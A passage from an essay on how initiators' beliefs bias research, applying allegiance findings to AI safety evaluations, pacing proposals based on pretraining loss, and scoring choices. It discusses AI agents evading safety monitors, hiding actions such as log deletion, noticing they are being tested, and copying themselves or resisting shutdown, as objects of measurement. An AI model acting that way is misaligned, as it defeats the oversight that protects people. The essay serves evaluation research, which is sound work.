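The studies above mostly concern trials that compared one therapy with another. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, examined trials that compared a therapy with a control, such as usual care or a waiting list. They searched 240 randomised trials from 30 Cochrane meta-analyses for signs of allegiance, such as an author who had invented the therapy or trained the therapists. The therapy's apparent effect,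 measured as an odds ratio, was 1.31 times as large (1.03 to 1.66) in trials with such signs as in the other trials. If a therapy doubled the odds of recovery in the other trials, it would multiply the odds by about 2.6 in trials with signs of allegiance.

The results behind this average vary a lot. The difference went the other way in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, and Dragioti and colleagues found no significant effect for cognitive behavioural therapy, the most studied type. The ratio rose to 2.39 (1.15 to 4.99) where an author had both developed the therapy and supervised or trained the therapists. That estimate comes from only six meta-analyses, but it makes sense, because someone who believes in a method and also directs the people applying it has more ways to affect the outcome.

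Other evidence points to the same stage of the work. Some trials check "treatment integrity", meaning whether therapists delivered the therapy as the protocol described. Dragioti and colleagues found an allegiance effect in trials without this check (1.54) and none in trials with it (0.99), although the estimates are so imprecise that the true values could be the same.

*Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?* (Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues, 2012) examined 39 trials in which the same therapists delivered more than one therapy. The researchers' allegiance to a therapy strongly influenced the outcome in trials that did not control for the therapists' own preferences, but made no difference in trials that reported doing so. Only six of the 39 trials reported such controls, so the finding that they remove the influence rests on little evidence.

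Readers can rarely correct for researchers' allegiance themselves. The vast majority of psychotherapy trials and meta-analyses in leading journals did not report it, according to National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance*, a summary on a website that reviews mental health research. Journals routinely ask researchers to disclose financial interests, but a belief leaves no record of payment that could reveal it.

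### Do researchers back a treatment because it works?

A correlation between belief and results does not show that the belief caused the results. A therapist who has watched a treatment help hundreds of patients will come to believe in it, and if the treatment really is better, a fair trial will confirm it. Correcting that trial for allegiance would remove a real difference. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* warns against treating allegiance as a proven cause when the evidence shows only a possible one. AI critics and developers can make the same defence. A critic may expect a model to fail because the critic has seen similar models fail, and a developer may expect its safeguards to hold because they held last time.

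In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested whether researchers merely prefer the treatments that work better. They looked only at trials comparing different versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, which earlier evidence suggested were equally effective. If researchers merely prefer what works, their preference for one treatment, called allegiance, should not predict the results of these trials. Across 29 comparisons from 20 studies, allegiance still explained 12% of the variance. The test depends on the assumption of equal effectiveness, and two therapies that do equally well on average may still differ for a particular group of patients.

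An earlier analysis of 79 comparisons by Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011) found that the link between allegiance and outcome was stronger where the methods were weaker. If the favored treatments were really better, their advantage should show up at least as clearly in careful trials as in careless ones. Part of the link also came from the choice of rival treatment, since the treatments in a comparison differed in how well-conceived they were. Dragioti and colleagues, however, found no clear pattern using a general checklist of trial quality, so protection against allegiance effects may come from particular safeguards and not from a high overall score.

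The most direct test compares results from researchers who disagree. Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, assembled 19 pairs of studies. Both studies in a pair compared the same two therapies for the same disorder, but the two research teams preferred opposite therapies. If one therapy is truly better, both teams should find that it is. A pair counted as a sign of bias if each team found its own preferred therapy better, or if one team did and the other found no difference.

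Ten of the 19 pairs fitted this pattern. *ALLEGIANCE ASSOCIATION OR BIAS?* (Zimmerman, 2021), the dissertation behind the paper, reports that five of the seven most closely matched pairs did, while real differences between the treatments best explained a minority of the 19. Small trials often disagree by chance, and chance can easily produce a win paired with a draw, so ten out of 19 is not the rate at which belief distorts research.

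Together, these tests make it hard to argue that researchers' beliefs merely follow the facts. How much those beliefs affect results remains uncertain, because none of the tests could assign beliefs to researchers at random. Belief probably has a modest influence on the average study and a large one on some, especially when the believer also directs the work.

### Spreading the work across laboratories

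One team's hopes and habits should matter less when several teams follow the same protocol. In *A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies*, Hunniford, Grudniewicz and colleagues (2023) checked whether such studies produce different results from single-laboratory ones in preclinical research, where scientists test possible treatments on animals. They found 16 experiments that two or more centres had run jointly, on conditions such as stroke, brain injury and diabetes. In nine of these, at least one centre did no animal experiments but handled other work, such as coordination or data processing. Fourteen of the 16 had tested whether a treatment worked, and the researchers matched these with 100 single-laboratory studies of the same treatments and diseases.

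Single laboratories reported the larger benefit in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The average gap was 0.72 standard deviations (0.43 to 1), which is large, since a standard deviation describes how much individual animals ordinarily differ. If single laboratories reported that a treatment shifted the average animal by 1.2 standard deviations, a joint study would typically have found about 0.5. Only five of the 16 joint studies reported clearly positive results, and seven found no significant effect.

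In comments that the journal eLife published alongside the paper, one reviewer suggested that because joint studies are slow and expensive, the researchers who take them on may be stricter than average. If so, the smaller effects would be due mostly to the researchers' strictness rather than to the joint arrangement.

Hunniford and colleagues answered by looking at researchers who had done both kinds of study. For ten of the joint studies, members of the team had also written one or more of the matched single-laboratory papers. Across all 14 comparisons, the median effect in single laboratories was 4.18 times as large as in the joint studies. Among these teams, it was 2.50 times as large. The same people tended to report bigger effects when they worked alone, which suggests that the arrangement matters. But the ratio was lower for them than for the full set, as one would expect if strict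 researchers accounted for part of the gap. With 11 papers and ratios between 0.35 and 17.63, neither inference is secure. Another reviewer thought that further analysis of such small groups could not settle the matter and advised Hunniford and colleagues to state both explanations.

The joint studies were also larger, with a median of 111 animals compared with 19 in the single-laboratory studies. Hunniford and colleagues replied that more animals should make an estimate more precise without making it smaller. That is true if every study is published, but if small studies are published mainly when they find something striking, the published ones will exaggerate the effect, whatever anyone believed beforehand. The joint studies also took more precautions against bias: 69% used at least three of five recognised practices, such as random assignment, compared with 22% of the single-laboratory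 studies. The comparison therefore reflects the combined effect of more people, more animals and better methods, and does not isolate the influence of the beliefs of whoever started the work.

Coordination takes effort. *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* (2026) describes the experience of 17 German projects that retested earlier findings in several laboratories. Established procedures sometimes failed when another laboratory tried them, equipment differed, and some laboratories blinded their staff inconsistently. Its recommendations include a central protocol, trial runs and a dedicated coordinator who monitors the participants during the work. A coordinator who only sent out instructions and collected answers would have missed most of these problems.

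### How much of this applies to AI evaluations?

The drug figures need the most care because carelessness affects drug sponsors and AI developers in opposite ways. Missed doses and poor measurements make a working drug look useless, which hurts the sponsor. In a test for dangerous abilities, poor tools and too few attempts make a capable model look safe, so a developer that wants reassurance can get it by doing less. A critic usually has to work harder to find danger, but can benefit from generous scoring, such as counting the loophole successes that reviewers removed from METR's GPT-5.4 result.

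A better medical comparison for AI safety testing is therefore whether sponsored trials find fewer harms, but Cochrane has little evidence on this. Sponsored studies reported reassuring results on harms 1.37 times as often as other studies, but that estimate comes from four papers. Its confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could report such results anywhere from about a third less often to almost three times as often.

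In animal studies of chemicals and drugs, the link between sponsorship and results is also inconsistent. In their exchange with the reviewers, Hunniford and colleagues cited work by Lisa Bero and others on atrazine, a weedkiller, in which industry-sponsored studies were less likely to find harm. For statins, which lower cholesterol, studies without industry sponsorship reported larger benefits. A sponsor's interest is a reason to check a result, but it doesn't reliably indicate how far, or even in which direction, the result is wrong.

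Chemical safety also resembles AI in that manufacturers do most of the safety testing on their own products. *Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies* (Conrad and Becker, 2010) argues that regulators should judge such tests by fixed criteria, regardless of who paid for them. The criteria include disclosure of funding, release of the data and the investigator's right to publish without the sponsor's approval. The argument suited Becker's employer, the American Chemistry Council, which is the manufacturers' trade association, but that does not make it wrong. Cochrane's finding is a more serious problem for the argument. If sponsored drug trials pass the usual quality checks and still favour the sponsor, a checklist for AI tests could miss the same kind of bias. The checklist would at least have to cover the choice of question and whether the conclusions match the results.

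The evidence on conclusions applies best to AI evaluations. Deciding whether a company's safeguards are adequate is similar to reviewing the research on passive smoking, as both involve weighing mixed evidence without a formula that dictates the answer. METR, for example, had no benchmark score that determined when to call a rogue deployment "plausible". The size of the tobacco effect should not be assumed to hold for AI, since the tobacco industry had an unusually strong interest in one particular answer. But an AI study with flawless data could still reach a conclusion that the data do not support, whether a developer, a critic or a foundation started it.

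Allegiance research applies fairly well to the testing stage. An engineer who writes prompts and decides when to stop trying has a role rather like the therapist's, and usually knows which result colleagues are hoping for. That preference could affect the result considerably, since the budget alone made a large difference in the UK institute's network-attack test. But nobody can repeat a course of therapy with the same patient as if the first had never happened, whereas an AI evaluator can save every transcript, run the model again and have someone else score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Those checks, together with a preregistered scoring rule, could make the effect smaller in AI than in psychotherapy, but there is no reason to expect a smaller effect without them.

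The result from animal laboratories applies least well to AI developers. Those laboratories all tested the same treatment, so the others' results diluted any one laboratory's mistakes. Under a common protocol for AI developers, each company, such as OpenAI or Google, tests its own model. If one company makes a half-hearted attempt, the other companies' results can't correct its score. Adding more developers makes the study broader, but each model still has only one tester. To get the benefit seen in animal research, several teams would have to test the same model, as the government institutes did with Llama 3.1.

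Few teams have the skill, computing power and access to evaluate an unreleased model, and they have little time. By the end of a study as long as METR's pilot, the developer may have moved on to a new model. A second team with the opposite expectations would then be testing a different model, and nobody could tell whether a different result came from the team or the model. This makes it hard to create matched pairs like those Zimmerman and Marcus used. An adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design one study together, avoids the delay because both sides test the same version at the same time. Developers could also keep the tested version available to outside evaluators after replacing it, so that a later team could repeat the work.

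## How does an initiator's view shape the question and the measure?

An initiator's view can affect every part of a study's framing, from the choice of risk to the default conclusion when the evidence is unclear. Careful testing cannot correct a poor framing choice, because the testers can only answer the question in the protocol.

Two honest initiators might both want a sound study of whether AI agents are safe to use. One directs a foundation and fears that people could lose control of such systems. The other leads safety work at a developer and thinks its current safeguards are good enough.

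The foundation director and the developer would probably begin by choosing different risks. The director may want to test whether agents working inside an AI company could escape supervision, since such a failure might be irreversible. The developer may prefer to test how often agents leak customers' data or fall for fraud, since these failures already happen and testers can count them. A company can also steer the choice by listing the areas it wants outsiders to assess, as OpenAI does. Few teams can do this work, so a study of one risk often delays a study of another.

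Suppose the two agree to measure how well agents handle long projects, using METR's time horizon. They still have to choose a success rate, which is 50% in METR's best-known figure. The foundation director may accept that, because an agent trying to escape might need to succeed only once. The developer may want 95%, because a long scheme has many steps and one mistake could expose it. The higher rate gives the same model a much shorter time horizon.

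The scale can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who expects rapid progress can report an early tenfold jump accurately and still give the wrong impression.

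Suppose the two next set a threshold, agreeing that a company must add safeguards when a model's time horizon reaches 20 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual difference between people would move the estimated horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 12 hours might then have a true horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The foundation director would want to act at a measured 8 or 9 hours, so that a model with a true horizon of 20 hours would not be missed. The developer would object that this holds back many models whose true horizons are well below the agreed limit.

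The doubling time of horizons is more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. A threshold based on the speed of progress would avoid much of the measurement error, but it would not show what a company's current model can do.

Even a clean test result leaves room for disagreement. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability in 70% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. Before the test, the foundation director put the chance that the model had the ability at 50%, and the developer put it at 5%. If the test finds nothing, the director should lower that estimate to 23%, and the developer to about 1.6%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the director will call the result inconclusive and the developer will call it reassuring. A coordinator cannot determine the right default conclusion from the data, so the two have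 to agree in advance how thorough a search must be before a clean result counts as evidence of safety.

### A proposal to pace AI by its pretraining loss

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly over how to measure progress in order to pace AI development, which means slowing it or holding it at agreed points until safety work catches up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, began the exchange with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. He had already argued, in an essay that Fortune (2026) described in September, that the risks of accelerating AI development were growing and that neither the industry nor governments were ready.

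During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then test it on text they have held out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in the test text, the developer looks up the probability that the model gave to it, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

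loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave the first one. This loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values are better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki's choice of measure follows from his view that intelligence comes mainly from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text, and that most other techniques only harness the result. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what those abilities will be. He wants developers to agree on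 limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. The two curves can't be put on one scale, because OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, Anthropic used different data, and the companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the page into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other divides it into 1,300, its loss per token is 0.69, which is inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities, even though its model predicts the page no better.

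Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI employees quickly answered that they were not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy. Davidmanheim complained that people who propose a common rule in good faith should not leave their rivals to explain why it needs adjusting. An initiator can benefit from a choice of unit without intending to, and a competitor will notice first.

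### Kaplan's objection

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised OpenAI for sharing its data and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

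His example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but a capability score of only 137. If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

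Anthropic's own models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

The two other drawbacks concern how companies would respond to a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on a Japanese news site, Kaplan warned that developers could shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation, and that a limit would push work towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Faisal reports that Kaplan would instead combine a capability score with tests of whether models can evade safety monitors and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and have auditors inside the companies check the figures.

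Kaplan's alternative also has framing problems. Someone has to choose the benchmarks for a capability index, and Anthropic itself calculated the scores in his example. A coordinator would have to check that index as carefully as it would check OpenAI's loss figures.

Kaplan and Pachocki agree more than their exchange suggests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki himself named progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies as weaknesses of his measure. Kaplan wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and Pachocki wants limits that hold until people can monitor AI better. Both work for developers and worry about AI, but they prefer different measures because they disagree about how much of a model's ability its loss captures. So knowing that an initiator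 is worried about AI is not enough to predict which measure they will choose.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on loss would miss. Ivanov used the loss and release date of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% (35% to 75%) of the usual pace continued without improvement in loss. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a limit gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

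### METR's reading of the data

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report on a Swedish news site, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. METR also thought that Anthropic's loss had fallen faster in 2026, though the change was less clear.

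gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objected that METR, which has long warned about rapid progress, had left out an ordinary explanation for the sevenfold acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and may then have fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. The loss would drop sharply even if the underlying pace of research had not changed. gw does not insist that this is true, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that collects reactions to the proposal, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact. The blogger doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test dataset is small.

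Techkoll reports that neither METR's capability index nor Epoch AI's has a break in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggested that the indexes may differ from loss because models vary in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, which improves index scores but not loss. Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. On OpenAI's loss measure, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. An initiator in 2025 would therefore have reported that progress had almost stopped if they had chosen loss, or that it had nearly doubled in speed if they had chosen Epoch AI's index.

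### What a coordinator would have to fix first

A common held-out dataset is the obvious starting point, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily. The coordinator would need to use text written after every model's training cutoff and keep it secret until the test. To correct for differences in how models split text into tokens, it could divide the total by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

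A shared dataset would still not make the comparison entirely fair, because a model trained on a lot of code will predict code well, whatever else it can do. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), who trained models on different collections of text in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose not to compare them by loss on a fixed dataset. Critics raised this objection to OpenAI's figures, since recent models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code.

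Ivanov's results are more encouraging. He measured loss on three mixtures of data (web text, code and miscellaneous material), each made up of three datasets, and the choice of mixture hardly affected his main result. Results from single datasets agreed less consistently, so a coordinator should use several. But nobody had tuned those models to meet a limit, and companies subject to a limit might tune theirs.

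Larsen and colleagues use an extreme example to show how easy cheating could be. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero makes the loss infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but detecting subtler ones would require reading the company's training code and data, and perhaps retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. Companies might also switch to a training method that does not predict one token at a time, and people could then honestly disagree about whether they were gaming the measure.

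The coordinator would also have to specify which models count. According to Faisal, the lowest point on Anthropic's curve is an unreleased system that Anthropic uses internally. A rule that covered only released models would exclude it.

The hardest item is the milestone for lifting a limit. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A cautious initiator might demand that the new tool catch nearly every deliberate attempt to deceive it, while an unworried one might accept a tool that works as well as today's. Pachocki did not say who would decide. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal if a reasonable third party decides, but they want the limit to cover research on better training methods too. Otherwise companies would accumulate improvements while the limit held and could use them all at once when it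 ended.

### Who has to prove what?

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence think capability testing is badly framed. They argue that because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and nobody can agree on how likely this is, a company should have to prove that its research will not end in catastrophe. Evaluators instead let companies continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the people who suspect danger. UK AISI acknowledges that evaluators cannot prove safety on a company's behalf either.

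Defenders of testing reply that the law already places the burden on anyone who wants a restriction. In many countries, companies may do whatever lawmakers have not forbidden, so supporters of a restriction have to persuade lawmakers, and test results help. Defenders point to drug regulation in the United States, where the government only gradually made manufacturers prove that their products were safe and effective. They add that some AI laws now exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that a government can more easily require testing if competent testers are already working.

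The defenders make a good case for having evaluators but do not fully answer the complaint about framing. A study that can only report "danger found" or "no danger found" will tend to favour the company, because a weak search produces the second result. METR partly avoided this in its pilot by also arguing that there was an upper limit on what the agents could do. A coordinator can go further and have the protocol require a company to assume its model has an ability unless the tests rule it out. That rule burdens developers if the tests are poor, as they often are, and a developer could reasonably ask for it to apply only to the gravest risks.

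Another way to shift the burden is to ask the company for a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe, and have outsiders try to refute it. Larsen and colleagues think a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a limit on loss, because the promise involves no concrete number. The initiator may therefore have to choose between a measure that is easy to check and one that addresses the danger directly.

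Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, questions a premise that both sides share. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders merely to verify what companies claim. Auditors can only verify claims precise enough to be false, and companies rarely make such claims about this risk. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them.

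She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about the danger, look for many kinds of evidence, and publish as much of it as possible so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Other companies could copy safety practices that work, and outside scientists could see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

Cotra's approach gives the investigator more influence over the framing, because someone has to decide which hypotheses to pursue. The approach also suits METR, which does this kind of investigation. Publication helps readers find mistakes in the evidence an investigator collected, but it doesn't help them find evidence that nobody thought to collect. None of this refutes her point about verification. If she is right, an initiator who asks a coordinator to "verify" that a company is safe has already assumed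 that someone knows what to check, and the checklist will probably come from the company's own description of its safeguards.

### Designing the study with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and say beforehand which results would count against their views. A neutral team usually runs the study. Each side can object to a measure that favours the other, and neither can dismiss an unfavourable result by saying the test was unfair. Since an allegiance effect can arise without dishonesty, this approach is more promising than asking researchers to set their beliefs aside. It also makes use of the expertise of people with strong opinions.

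The Cogitate Consortium tried this with two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a major part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness arises mainly towards the back of the brain, in networks whose parts are strongly interconnected. Supporters of each theory had mostly run their own experiments and got results that favoured their own theory.

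Leading proponents of both theories agreed on the experiments and committed to opposing predictions, which the consortium preregistered. Researchers with no stake in either theory then collected and analysed the data in several laboratories, without the proponents' involvement. The team recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for different lengths of time. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back would stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the image was visible.

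The consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025, and both theories failed important tests. The researchers generally did not find the second burst that workspace theory predicted, and the front of the brain carried less information about some features of the images than expected. Activity at the back lasted as long as the image, as integrated information theory predicted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation that the theory also predicted. Without the agreed predictions, supporters of each theory could have claimed success by pointing to the results that suited them.

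Proponents of both theories kept their views and disagreed about how much the failed predictions mattered. Some outsiders rejected the framing altogether. After early results appeared in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They praised the execution of the experiments but argued that the predictions had little to do with the theory's central ideas. The collaboration had kept the theorists' hopes from influencing the data, but the theorists, rather than people who accepted neither theory, had still chosen the question.

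In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to AI risk by bringing together 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or a comparable disaster by 2100. The concerned participants were experts in AI and its risks, and the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The two groups spent several weeks discussing each other's arguments and looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind.

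*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's report, gives a median estimate of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes they found was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

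The institute found little sign that the two sides had misunderstood each other or expected very different things to happen before 2030. They differed more about the longer run and about how the world generally works. The two sides agreed more than they had expected on a broader question. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

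A single safety evaluation is therefore unlikely to settle the debate about AI risk. If worried and unworried people expect similar things from the next few years, a test of current models will surprise neither side much. Adversarial collaboration is more useful for a narrower dispute in which the two sides predict different results, and the argument over pretraining loss is a good candidate. Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, while Kaplan thinks that loss misses much of what makes models capable. A coordinator could ask both to predict how well a set of models will evade safety monitors, with Pachocki using only the loss and Kaplan using only the capability index. Both companies already have suitable models, including several with nearly the same loss, so the coordinator could run the comparison before anyone agrees to a limit.

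## How can a view enter the testing and scoring, and which procedures keep it out?

If Pachocki and Kaplan agreed to test how well a set of models evade safety monitors, that would settle the question and the measure, but an engineer would still have to write the scenarios, run them and decide how to count what the models did. Each step can be done in several defensible ways, and the same freedom in analysis led government institutes to different results for a single Meta model.

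### The choices that remain open

The engineer first has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation. Extra effort can raise a score. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that a larger budget of tokens or tool calls can also change which strategies an agent adopts, so an engineer who keeps trying may see behaviour that one who stops early would miss.

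Testers' expectations can also enter through the test scenarios. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests for sabotage, a second AI model, the evaluator, played the user and made up the output of the computer tools. It was told that its ultimate goal was to find misalignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports that on ordinary research tasks this sometimes led the evaluator to turn a harmless request into a worrying one. For example, a task about improving a model's mathematics became one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, and models sometimes refused it. When the institute removed this pressure from the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused slightly more. An expectation in the instructions can therefore change a result, though not always in the direction the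 writer intended.

The number of runs matters most when a model is close to the limit. If a model breaks a rule in 4% of runs and the protocol allows less than 3%, an engineer who does 100 runs has about a 23% chance of seeing two or fewer violations and passing the model. With 1,000 runs, the chance of a pass falls to about 4%. An engineer who checks the total after every hundred runs and stops at the first pass will clear the model more than 23% of the time. A critic can likewise make a safe model fail by continuing the runs until its violation rate crosses the limit.

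A view can enter just as easily through the scoring rules. The evaluator in the UK tests could rewind a conversation and try another approach, so one test could contain several branches. Suppose a model says in the first two branches that it may be in a test, but not in the third. Counting only the last branch gives a rate of zero, counting the remark if it occurs in any branch gives 100%, and averaging over the branches gives 67%. The institute measured all three rates separately.

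Vaccaro ran a simulation to measure how much such choices can change a result. The simulation tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro varied the model family, the prompts, the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things, in 2,430 combinations. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the opposite of anchoring. Some of that range must reflect real differences between models and questions, but a reader who saw only one of the results could not have known how widely they varied.

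### One set of runs, four results

Ordinary choices can decide whether a model passes. In an invented example, a developer runs 1,000 tests in which an AI agent could hide an action from its monitor, and the protocol allows violations in at most 3% of runs. In 20 runs, the agent clearly hides something. In another 40, the transcript is ambiguous; for example, the agent deletes a log file but may only have been tidying up. In 200 runs, the agent writes that it suspects it is being tested. Those 200 include 5 of the clear violations and 25 of the ambiguous cases.

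| | Clear violations only | Clear and ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 runs | 20 of 1,000 = 2.0% (pass) | 60 of 1,000 = 6.0% (fail) |
| Without the 200 runs in which the agent suspects a test | 15 of 800 = 1.9% (pass) | 30 of 800 = 3.75% (fail) |

A developer can argue that nobody should call a file deletion deceptive without evidence of intent. A critic can answer that an agent skilled at hiding its actions would leave just this kind of ambiguous evidence. Both arguments are reasonable, and in this example the verdict depends on which one the evaluator accepts.

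Excluding the 200 runs changes the rates but not the verdict, though it would change the verdict if the limit were 5%. One argument for excluding them is that an agent that suspects a test may not behave as it would at work. But the agent may have the same suspicion at work, and the UK institute found that models often mention the possibility of a test and then treat the task as real, which are both reasons to keep the runs.

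An exclusion rule of this kind could also treat developers unequally. In the UK institute's cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test 36.3% of the time when it reasoned before acting, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so 17.1% of the time. GPT-5 never did, but the institute could not read its reasoning, and GPT-5 also writes less when it uses tools. A coordinator who dropped every run that mentioned a possible test would have lost more than a third of Sonnet 4.5's results and none of GPT-5's, partly because Anthropic had let outsiders see more.

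The result is also subject to chance. With 20 clear violations in 1,000 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.3% to 3.1%, so even the most lenient count on the full set does not quite rule out a failure.

### Giving the same data to many teams

Researchers have measured this kind of disagreement in other fields. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates, as odds ratios, ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not.

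The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height. Colleagues' ratings of the quality of each analysis did not explain the spread in estimates. The two highest estimates were very imprecise, so the full range exaggerates the typical disagreement. Still, if only one team had done the study, there would have been a 31% chance that it reported no significant effect.

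In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about risky gains and losses. The teams tested nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular part of the brain, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority about whether the data supported a hypothesis, out of a possible maximum of 50%. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result. For three others 5.7% did, and for the remaining five between 21.4% and 37.1% did.

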